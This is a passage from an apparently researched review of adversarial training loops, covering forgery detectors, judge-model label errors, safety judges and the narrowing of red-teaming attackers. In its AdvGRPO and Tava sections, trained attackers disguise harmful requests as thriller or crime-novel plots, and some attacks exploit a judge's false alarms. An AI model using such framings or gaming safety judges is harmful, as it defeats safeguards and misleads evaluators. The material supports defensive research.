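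The researchers and other specialists wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten paragraphs without a model. For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary sentences gave the best results. By round 20, the order had reversed, and training on the data written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy. That was 26% fewer errors than with the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the ordinary data. The updated model's data also beat the fixed model's data. The researchers trained each final model with five random seeds, and both differences were statistically significant.

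The amount of data can't explain this, because the updated group ended up with fewer verified sentences than the group with no model (6,911 versus 7,684). But its sentences were longer, more complex and more varied, and ordinary data with the same variety might have done as well. The share of sentences that fooled the updated model fell as the model improved, while the share that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant.

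Even after 20 rounds, the advantage didn't carry over to two outside test sets, HANS and part of MNLI, where the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. Wallace and colleagues therefore show that long-running feedback can help on new examples of the same narrow task, but not that it makes a model more robust in general. Gains on tests like CHILLGuard's, which share a generator with the training data, may also fail to carry over to other data.

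### SPARED's image editor and detector

*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran most of these controls on an automatic loop. The generator, Alibaba's image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, receives a real photograph and an instruction to change something in it. The detector, a 9-billion-parameter model also from Alibaba, writes out its reasoning about an image and judges it real or fake.

The training data includes each edited image together with its original. In many forgery datasets, the real and fake images come from different sources, so a detector can tell them apart by resolution or compression without learning anything about forgery. An edited photograph has nearly the same content, composition and resolution as its original, so the main difference between them is the trace of the edit.

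The editor could fool the detector most easily by changing almost nothing. To prevent this, a separate frozen model scores how faithfully the edit follows the instruction, from 0 to 1, and the editor's reward depends on that score:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if faithfulness} \ge 0.7 \text{ and the detector misjudges at least one image of the pair} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The editor also earns this reward when the detector mistakes the untouched original for a fake. Bao and colleagues say that this steers the new data towards the detector's errors on real photographs. But the editor can't change the original, and every round uses the same photographs. If the detector misjudges an original, any faithful edit of it earns the full reward, however easy the edit is to spot. At the shared starting point of the experiments below, the detector misjudged 41% of the real photographs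 in the main benchmark. If the share was similar in training, the editor often received a reward simply for following instructions.

The detector's own reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and its explanation earns nothing. The two models train in turns:

1. The detector learns the answer format from existing examples.
2. The untrained editor alters a fixed set of photographs, and the detector trains on the resulting pairs by GRPO.
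3. The editor trains against a frozen copy of the detector.
4. The trained editor alters the same photographs again, and the detector trains on the new pairs.
5. Steps 3 and 4 happen once more.

All the comparisons start from the detector as it is after step 2, before its errors have influenced the editor.

### What SPARED's controls show

The main benchmark, from *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 fakes, some generated from scratch and the rest edited from real photographs. It isn't fully independent of the loop, because an earlier version of the same Qwen editor is one of the three models that made the edited fakes. Bao and colleagues also took the examples for step 1 from the benchmark's training data. All versions of the detector share these advantages, so comparing them is still fair. The second benchmark,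 AnomReason-Deepfake, was not used in training.

| Training after the shared start | Accuracy, main benchmark | Accuracy, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| More training on the old pairs (4.7 times the budget) | 74.3% | 88.0% |
| New photographs, frozen editor (7.1 times the budget) | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| One adversarial round | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| One round, unpaired images | 73.2% | 85.2% |
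| One round, no faithfulness condition | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Two adversarial rounds | 79.5% | 92.2% |

On the main benchmark, two adversarial rounds add 7.4 points. In the equation above, more training contributes 2.2 of these, fresh data −0.6, and feedback 5.8. The comparison favours the controls, which had several times the budget and whose scores appear to come from their best points in training. The run on old pairs peaked early and then declined, as the share of real photographs it recognised fell from above 60% to below 50%. The run with a frozen editor peaked at 73.7% and then fluctuated below that.

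The evidence for a single round is much weaker. On the second benchmark, more training on the old pairs did slightly better than an adversarial round. On the main benchmark, the adversarial round did better by 1.7 points, or 34 of 2,000 images. If the two detectors disagreed on more than about 300 images, a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance. The lead after two rounds, 5.2 points or 104 images, is too large for the choice of test images to explain.

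The gain could still reflect luck in training. The paper's main text reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals for either the loop or the controls. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points, even the 5.2-point lead would not be clearly distinguishable from chance. Luck is less likely because the scores rose in both rounds and on both benchmarks, but the second round continues from the first, so these are not independent trials.

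Bao and colleagues conclude that the gains require an editor that keeps learning to fool the current detector. Their controls support only the narrower claim that two rounds with a trained editor did better than training with an untrained one. They did not test an editor that was trained once and then frozen for the second round. That test matters because freezing the attacker after its warm-up made MAGIC's defender harder to break, although GPT-Red's comparison favoured a trained attacker. They also did not test an editor trained only to follow instructions, which would show how much of the gain comes from better edits in general. This matters because the reward often ignores whether the edit fooled the detector.

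Feedback can also do harm if the faithfulness condition is removed. Without it, the editor passed the faithfulness check 9.6 percentage points less often, its typical edit shrank by 27%, and it fooled the frozen detector slightly more. A detector trained on the resulting images recognised 95.1% of the fakes but only 38.2% of the real photographs, probably because the barely altered images were labelled fake and it learned to classify realistic photographs as fake too. This extra round of training lowered its accuracy by more than five points, to 66.7%.

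To test the pairing, Bao and colleagues kept the same fakes but replaced each original with an unrelated real photograph. The gain from one round fell from 3.9 points to 1.1, so most of that round's benefit depended on how they assembled the data. A trained editor couldn't make up for a poor choice of real images.

Most of the improvement over the two rounds came from fewer false alarms. The detector correctly identified 70.2% of real photographs, up from 59.3%, and 88.8% of fakes, up from 84.9%. The final version still labels about 30% of real photographs as fake, which is far too many for automatic use on a service where most images are real.

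### A loss behind a rising average

Bao and colleagues also tested the detector on Holmes-Set, a benchmark of fully synthetic images from ten generator families that they hadn't used in training. Average accuracy rose from 65.7% after step 1 to 84.5% at the shared starting point, then to 90.2% and 92.8% after the two adversarial rounds. About 70% of that improvement came before the editor had received any feedback.

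In the last round, accuracy on images from one family, Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%, while it rose on the other nine. Bao and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward doesn't control how difficult the examples are for each family, so the detector can get worse at a type of image that the harder data no longer resemble. Adding training data that included examples from the benchmark brought the score back up to 84.3%. This shows that the detector could still learn the family, but it doesn't explain the drop. The main text gives the controls' scores only for the other two benchmarks. Without their scores on Holmes-Set and some repeated runs, we can't tell whether the drop came from the feedback, from longer training on edited photographs, or from something particular to that run.

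## Keeping labels correct when nobody checks them

When no person checks the labels in a loop, they come from the seed or the generator's instructions, from a program, or from a judge model.

Asking for more varied rewrites makes the labels they inherit from the original examples less reliable, because a bigger change is more likely to alter an example's class. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at the bank Capital One in which each rewrite must differ from its original by a minimum amount, and a second language model checks that the label still applies. The label depends more on that second model as rewrites move further from the original.

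A program gives the same answer every time, but it may check the wrong thing. A script that looks for phone numbers misses those written out in words and flags invented ones. GPT-Red's attackers exploited this kind of gap with harmless requests whose natural answers failed an automatic check. Labels based on an example's origin are also exact but not always useful, so SPARED needed its faithfulness condition to exclude "fake" images that the editor had barely changed.

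A judge model can label almost anything, but its errors are harder to predict, and a generator trained on its labels may learn to produce examples that the judge mislabels.

### Why a better detector collects worse labels

Even a low rate of wrong labels can ruin a set of hard examples. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 rewrites, and 5% of them change class but keep their old labels. A detector with 95% accuracy classifies about 47.5 of these 50 correctly, but the loop records each one as a mistake because it doesn't match the old label. The detector also gets about 47.5 of the other 950 wrong, so half of its apparent mistakes come from wrong labels.

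In general, if a share $e$ of the rewrites has changed class and the detector is right with probability $a$, the mislabelled share of its apparent mistakes is

$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

| Rewrites that changed class | Detector 80% accurate | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 31% | 50% | 68% | 92% |

When the detector's error rate equals the rate of wrong labels, half of its "hard examples" are mislabeled ones that it got right. Once the detector does better than that, most of them are. The loop's own score also becomes misleading. With 5% wrong labels, a detector that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 5.9% of the time.

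The formula assumes two classes and a detector equally accurate on both, whether or not a rewrite has changed class. Many changed rewrites are probably borderline cases. If the detector gets only 70% of changed rewrites right, but still gets 95% of the rest right, the mislabelled share falls from 50% to 42%. With more than two classes the share is slightly higher, because a wrong guess about a changed rewrite usually won't match the old label.

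Training the generator can lower or raise the share of wrong labels among the detector's apparent mistakes. Harder rewrites lower it by causing more real mistakes. But the generator may also learn to change the class more often, as Ilin and colleagues' generator did, which raises it.

Checking the labels before looking for mistakes helps, but only partly. Suppose a judge removes 80% of the changed rewrites and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The mislabelled share drops from 50% to 17% for the 95% detector, and from 84% to 52% for the 99% detector. These figures assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's, which is often false.

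### Labels decided by a vote

Few papers measure how label accuracy changes over the rounds. One that does is Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, although its loop trains a model to solve maths problems and contains no detector. A Challenger model writes questions, and a Solver model answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

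$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the label, so three matching answers can be enough to set the label.

This design steers the loop towards questions on which a vote is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate analysis used Google's Gemini as the reference, continued for a fourth round, and also tested a version in which one model both wrote and answered the questions. The maths scores are averages over several benchmarks. The starting model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 42.6.

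| Round | Correct labels, two models | Maths score, two models | Correct labels, one model | Maths score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two references differ by 14 points in the third round, perhaps partly because the samples of questions differed. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini marks difficult maths perfectly, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure.

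Surprisingly, the score kept rising until about half of the labels were wrong. One explanation is that a hard question with an unreliable label can still improve the model more than an easy question with a good label. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger gave a score of only 45.0. Another explanation is that some of the gain had little to do with the labels. Random rewards raised the maths scores of an earlier Qwen model (see the previous section), and R-Zero gained 5 to 7 points on Qwen models but only 2 to 3 on models derived from Llama.

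Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual decline, because the decline doesn't begin at any fixed level of accuracy. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving when 49% were correct. This rules out a single threshold for all models, but smaller models may tolerate fewer wrong labels. They also suggest another cause, a loss of variety in the generated questions, which the next section covers.

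The single-model version had less accurate labels in every round and began to decline after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Many detector loops are set up similarly. In DuoGuard and CHILLGuard, for example, the model that rates the rewrites is the untrained version of the model that writes them.

Label accuracy doesn't have to fall. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started from some labelled problems, then labelled others itself and trained on them over three rounds. Its labels became more accurate each round, even though the problems got harder. The results probably differ from R-Zero's because these problems came from an existing pool, whereas R-Zero rewards a generator for finding questions that split the vote.

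### Safety judges on adversarial text

Developers usually validate a safety judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed test set, where agreement tends to be high. Text produced under attack can look quite different from the text in that set. For example, some attacks add strings of odd characters to a prompt, and the replies can be garbled or only partly compliant.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges did only slightly better, on average, than a coin flip on replies of this kind. The judges were Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3 and JailJudge, which HASTE uses to filter its attacks. To get the replies, the researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used another judge, StrongREJECT, to select the replies that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal)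 to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful.

That result comes from a test that used only replies one judge had already labeled harmful, correctly or not. The test therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and accuracy on all replies would be higher. But the selected replies matter most in a loop, because an attacker earns its reward from replies that a judge labels harmful.

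By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) as harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but it also says that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the apparent successes in this sample were false alarms. The sample isn't representative of every attack, so the figure doesn't give StrongREJECT's precision in general.

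Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker that collects 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One of the tested attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the researchers found that it benefited disproportionately from false alarms. Best-of-N involves no training, but an attacker that trains on the verdicts can learn which harmless replies a judge tends to flag and aim for them.

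The paper suggests multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. If only half of the flagged replies are harmful, a reported rate of 40% becomes 20%. This corrects the rate but doesn't identify which examples have wrong labels, so it can't clean a training set. Two other suggestions suit a loop better: requiring several flagged replies before counting an attack as a success, and avoiding requests that judges label inconsistently. The researchers released a set of requests that are judged more consistently, but a loop that uses only these won't train the detector on ambiguous requests.

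### Errors that judges and detectors share

One way to handle unreliable judges is to use several and keep only the examples on which they agree. This works well if the judges make unrelated mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how related the mistakes of ten language-model judges were in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same examples. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

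Even a correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors makes their agreement much less reliable. If each judge is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no examples and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of examples, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. At a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong on 2.9% of examples, and 3.4% of the labels they agree on are wrong. By the earlier formula, 3.4% wrong labels would account for about 40% of the apparent mistakes of a 95% detector.

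Shared errors between a judge and a detector cause a different problem, because they hide the detector's real mistakes. If both are wrong in the same way, the comparison finds no error and the example never enters the hard set. With the same 10% error rates, a judge with unrelated errors would hide 10% of the detector's mistakes, and a judge with a correlation of 0.21 would hide 29%. Training the detector on the judge's labels probably raises the correlation, so the loop may get worse at finding its own blind spots. (The effects of a biased judge over many rounds have their own section below.)

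Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial decision models, another kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given more computation. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Some of the "errors" may come from unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, or from disagreement among the raters. If so, better judges wouldn't remove them.

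Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates models that are more accurate. A detector more accurate than its judge would therefore look worse than it is, and the judge would be wrong in most of their disagreements.

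### Debate between models

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, report the largest measured benefit from checking labels automatically. Their system builds a filter for a custom rule, such as a ban on revealing employees' locations, from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the ways in which relevant cases can vary, along with specific instances of each.
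2. The system picks an instance and a label at random, and the model writes a borderline example to fit them, with a reason for the label.
3. An Advocate defends the label, whatever its merits, before two Judges, who may change their minds over two rounds.
4. If both Judges agree with the label in the same round, the example joins the training set.
5. Otherwise, the generator uses the Judges' objections to revise the example and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

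One rule applies when a user sends the same message three times. The generator wrote a conversation with three questions about betting payouts, two of them opposites, and labelled it as not repetitive. One Judge disagreed with the label in the first round, and both reversed their verdicts in the second. The revised conversation replaced one of the questions with something unrelated, which made the label much clearer.

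The ablation compares this procedure with training on unchecked examples, and with "self-refine", in which a single model criticises and revises its own examples.

| Test set | Debate | No checking | Self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-curated | 85% | 58% | 53% |
| Synthetic, with human-verified labels | 99% | 65% | 65% |

The 27-point gap is far too large to be chance, even with human-curated test sets of only 112 to 200 examples. If the two classes were roughly balanced, as Mazza and Levi intended, the filter trained on unchecked examples did little better than guessing. Asking a generator for borderline examples probably makes this worse, because those are the ones it is most likely to mislabel.

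The ablation doesn't show that the debate itself is responsible, because it has no version in which two Judges vote without hearing an Advocate. Such a vote alone might have removed most of the bad examples. Mazza and Levi attribute self-refine's failure to the model reinforcing its own first judgment, which fits R-Zero's single-model result. But self-refine may also do worse because it revises every example and has no independent vote to discard the bad ones.

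The generator, the Advocate and the Judges are all GPT-5-mini, so they probably share many errors. But a small GPT-4.1-nano model trained on the debated examples scored 89% on the human test for health advice, compared with 73% for GPT-5-mini when it classified the same texts directly. On the other three tasks, the two models scored within two points of each other. Separate calls to one model can evidently catch many bad examples, though not the mistakes that every call makes.

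Revising and resubmitting also gives bad examples more chances to pass. Suppose a panel wrongly accepts 10% of mislabelled examples, and the generator keeps the wrong label through five attempts. If the panel's errors are independent across attempts, the example has a 41% chance of being accepted. GRAID also sends failed rewrites back with instructions for another try, so the same concern applies. Discarding failures immediately would avoid this, but would lose difficult examples that a revision could have saved.

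### What a small amount of human work adds

People can label a sample and let software extend the labels to similar examples. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, used this approach to build a detector of health advice in chatbot replies. They generated text resembling real chatbot output, grouped it into clusters, and had people do a small amount of labeling guided by the clusters. The resulting detector beat GPT-4o by up to 3.48% with about 1/400 as many parameters. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the human labels, because the generated text also differs from ordinary training data. Texts also inherit labels from their cluster in this approach, and those labels are most likely to be wrong for borderline texts that resemble the rest of the cluster but belong to the other class.

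Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured the value of human-written examples more directly, on eight datasets for fact-checking and answering questions about a text. They kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human-written examples with ones written by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% of the data usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including as few as 125 human-written ones reliably gave better results than using only synthetic data.

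They also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. They fitted a curve $y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$ to the scores $y$ of models trained on $x$ synthetic examples, then found the size at which the curve reached the score $y^*$ of a mixed training set:

$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

The median was about 16,900 extra examples on WANLI and 237 on FEVER, both fact-checking datasets. These are rough estimates because the exponential magnifies small differences in the score. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the median was 37,000 and the mean was 282,000.

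The human examples may have helped by showing the model what real questions look like rather than by providing better labels, since the synthetic questions were longer and copied more of their wording from the source text. The human examples still helped when the test came from a different dataset, so the model is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one group of annotators.

None of the studies cited here compares the same loop with and without people checking the generated examples. The nearest comparison is in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), whose team overlaps with R-Zero's. Their system, R-Few, adds a small share of the public WebInstruct dataset to the R-Zero loop. The Challenger receives up to five of these examples before writing a question, and the Solver trains on them alongside the generated questions. Scores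 are averages over nine benchmarks in maths and general reasoning, for Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Source of the labels | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running computer code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Answers found in documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | Majority vote, plus about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
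| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | Majority vote, plus about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All of WebInstruct, no loop | 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples in R-Few add 1.4 to 3 points to R-Zero, but nobody checks the generated questions, and their labels still come from a vote. The gain could come from better questions or just from the extra training data.

The table also includes two systems whose labels don't depend on a vote. Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code, did slightly worse than R-Zero, while SPICE did better. The figures for both come from an earlier paper, and the training tasks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of correct labels. It does suggest that a reliable check isn't enough if it limits the loop to tasks unlike those in the test, such as coding.

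A test of human review would run one loop twice from the same starting point, with people correcting or removing mislabelled examples in only one run. Reviewers could focus on the detector's apparent mistakes, where the wrong labels are concentrated. Checking a random 100 of these each round would estimate the share of these that are mislabelled to within about 10 percentage points. Similarly, for panels of judges, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find the errors the judges share, and choose a voting rule before applying it to new data.

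## Why the generated data become narrower

A loop that rewards success produces more of whatever succeeds and less of everything else. The "invisible" questions in Perez and colleagues' experiment are an early example. The data can narrow even if every label is correct and the judge makes no mistakes, because small differences in success rate are enough if they persist from round to round.

### How small advantages compound

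Suppose a generator writes several types of attack. Let $p_t(i)$ be the share of type $i$ in round $t$, and $s_i$ the rate at which that type succeeds. If the generator learns to imitate each round's successes, the shares change as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(i) = \frac{p_t(i)\, s_i}{\sum_j p_t(j)\, s_j}$$

If three types of attack start with equal shares and succeed 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, their shares after ten rounds are about 89.8%, 9.6% and 0.5%. The third type still succeeds 30% of the time, so an outside attacker could use it, but it rarely appears in the defender's training.

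The loop narrows the data but raises the average success rate only from 40% to 49%, and the rate can never pass 50%. The gain in each round equals the variance of the success rates divided by their mean, so the gains shrink as selection reduces that variance.

The output of a frozen generator can narrow in the same way if its successful outputs become its next prompts, as in HASTE. The formula assumes that success rates stay fixed, but in self-play they change if the defender learns to resist the most common type.

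### Repeated training on selected data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person or a classifier picks one of $K$ generated examples, usually one with a high reward $r$, and the next generator trains on the picks. When $K$ is very large, the update is

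$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_t}[e^{r(x')}]}$$

This is the earlier formula with $e^{r}$ in place of the success rate. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of it have the same result as maximising the reward once with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$. Each extra round therefore weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, even if nobody changes a setting. A small $K$ slows the process, because no example can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round.

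In the long run, the generator produces only the highest-reward examples that its starting version could write. Examples that tie for the highest reward all remain, in their original proportions to one another. A real loop would probably lose some of these too, because a type of example can disappear by chance when batches are finite.

Adding real data to every round prevents the collapse. In the three-type example, if half of each round's data keeps the original equal mix and the other half follows the selection formula, the shares settle at about 42%, 32% and 26%. This also makes the attacker less effective, with an average success rate of 41.6%.

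Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data if the selected examples make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, where $K$ is the number of candidates per pick. The condition seems stricter than necessary. In one of their experiments, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures per round, and a selection step kept 2,500, favouring those that a frozen classifier was confident about. The proportions of the ten picture classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward didn't explicitly favour any class. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 pictures implies about 20 candidates per pick, so the selected third of the training data was far above the theorem's limit of one twentieth.

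Later work qualifies this remedy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a generator if someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change with the model, which is closer to a loop with a learning defender. It still lists diversity collapse as a risk and real data as a stabiliser. Real attack data are often scarce, though, which is a common reason for building the loop.

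### AdvGRPO's thriller plots

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a clear case of narrowing. Their system, AdvGRPO, trains a separate attacker and defender with GRPO. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and scores several qualities of each exchange:

- The attacker earns a reward for a reply that is on topic and either harmful or detailed, and a smaller one for a coherent prompt that stays faithful to the original request.
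- The defender earns a reward for safe replies to attacks and helpful replies to harmless prompts, in equal proportion.

The system standardises each kind of reward separately before adding them up, so that no one kind dominates the total. The attacker first trains alone, because an untrained attacker loses too easily for the defender to learn much from it. The two then alternate every ten steps.

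The attackers became very effective. One with 14 billion parameters raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench from 33% to 79.5% with a single message, and from 60% to 91% in conversations of up to five turns. The defenders, all based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved too. The first four columns give attack success rates.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
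|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 23.7% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 2.0% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 81.2% |

With the larger attacker, training cut attack success by at least 75% on the first three benchmarks, but by only 39% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender improved less on DAN because its training attacks were too narrow. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a defender on more varied attacks. The comparison with AdvGame is also rough, because the AdvGame figures come from Paulus and colleagues, who measured quite different rates for the untrained model.

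The narrowing is easy to see in the published samples. Whatever the harmful request, the attacker almost always presented it as material for a thriller or crime novel.

They tried two remedies that act on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words or word fragments (tokens). One gives the attacker a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, which usually set the attack's direction. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the training signal to keep entropy about level. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, then had them write eight attacks per request. Embedding distance, explained below, is higher when the attacks are more varied.

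| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. Some attacks now used documentaries, screenplays or training courses, but they still presented the request as part of a harmless project. A somewhat larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy steady, but the thriller plots remained, because next-word entropy can be high even when a model always produces the same kind of story.

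### Tava's search for the cause

Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, studied the narrowing in two papers. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), repeats this kind of co-training with a simpler reward. A 14-billion-parameter attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a smaller defender replies. The attacker's reward is 1 if HarmBench's classifier labels the attack successful and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains with GRPO, and after every second attacker update, the defender trains with DPO on the successful attacks.

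To measure variety, Tava uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine distance between two embeddings is near 0 for texts that the encoder treats as alike. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks written for the same request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates, attack diversity retention (ADR) is

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

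A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means a quarter of that spread has been lost. The test uses 26 requests kept out of training, with eight attacks for each.

After 24 attacker updates, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Over those updates, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from below 5% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that used a hypothetical framing, such as a story or a thought experiment, made up 14% of the successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

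Tava ended the runs at this point partly for budget reasons, but had already seen that diversity had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75 in all three. The final confidence intervals may therefore be somewhat optimistic. The study also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what caused the fall.

The second paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compares three versions (arms) of the loop. One trains both models as before, one freezes the defender, and one halves the attacker's learning rate while still training the defender. All success figures below are for attacks on the untrained defender.

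| | Both models train | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava considers six possible causes:

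| Possible cause | Main evidence | Tava's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The defender blocks some attacks and leaves fewer that work | Attacks narrowed sooner with a frozen defender | Not required; defender updates delay narrowing |
| Some kinds of attack succeed more often regardless of training | Attacks most similar to an earlier success did 10 to 15 points better, in every arm | Present, but the source is unknown |
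| The success-only reward reinforces those attacks | Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general | Fits the records, but untested |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may be a skewed sample | The samples closely matched the full sets | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The arm with half the learning rate had only small updates and still narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
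| ADR falls because attacks get longer | Adjusting for length raised the final values by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

### The case against the success-only reward

Tava's preferred explanation combines the second and third causes. Some attacks have an advantage, and the reward makes them more common and does not favour an attack for being different. In each of 72 updates from the three earlier runs, starting with the first, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set.

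When both models trained, the attacks increasingly began with the same words. The most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped producing attacks that still worked about half the time.

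The selection formula roughly predicts how fast the most common opening spread. Between updates 7 and 12, that opening succeeded 35% of the time and other openings succeeded 21% of the time. If that ratio held, an opening would grow from 10% to 85% of attacks in about 8 rounds. With the later success rates of 62% and 52%, it would take about 22 rounds. The observed rise took between 10 and 17 updates. This is only a rough check, because a GRPO update isn't a simple reweighting and the most common opening can change between updates.

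Other evidence fits this explanation less well. If the reward simply multiplied successful families of attack, such as role play or hypothetical framing, a family that did well in one update should gain share in the next. The correlation between success and later gain in share was between 0.30 and 0.65 in the three new arms, but close to zero in the earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In one earlier run, the mix of families became more balanced while the attacks within each family grew more alike. The selection may therefore act on something more specific than a family, such as a particular opening or storyline. Tava never changed the reward, so the evidence that it causes the narrowing is only correlational. Another arm that also rewards novelty would test this directly.

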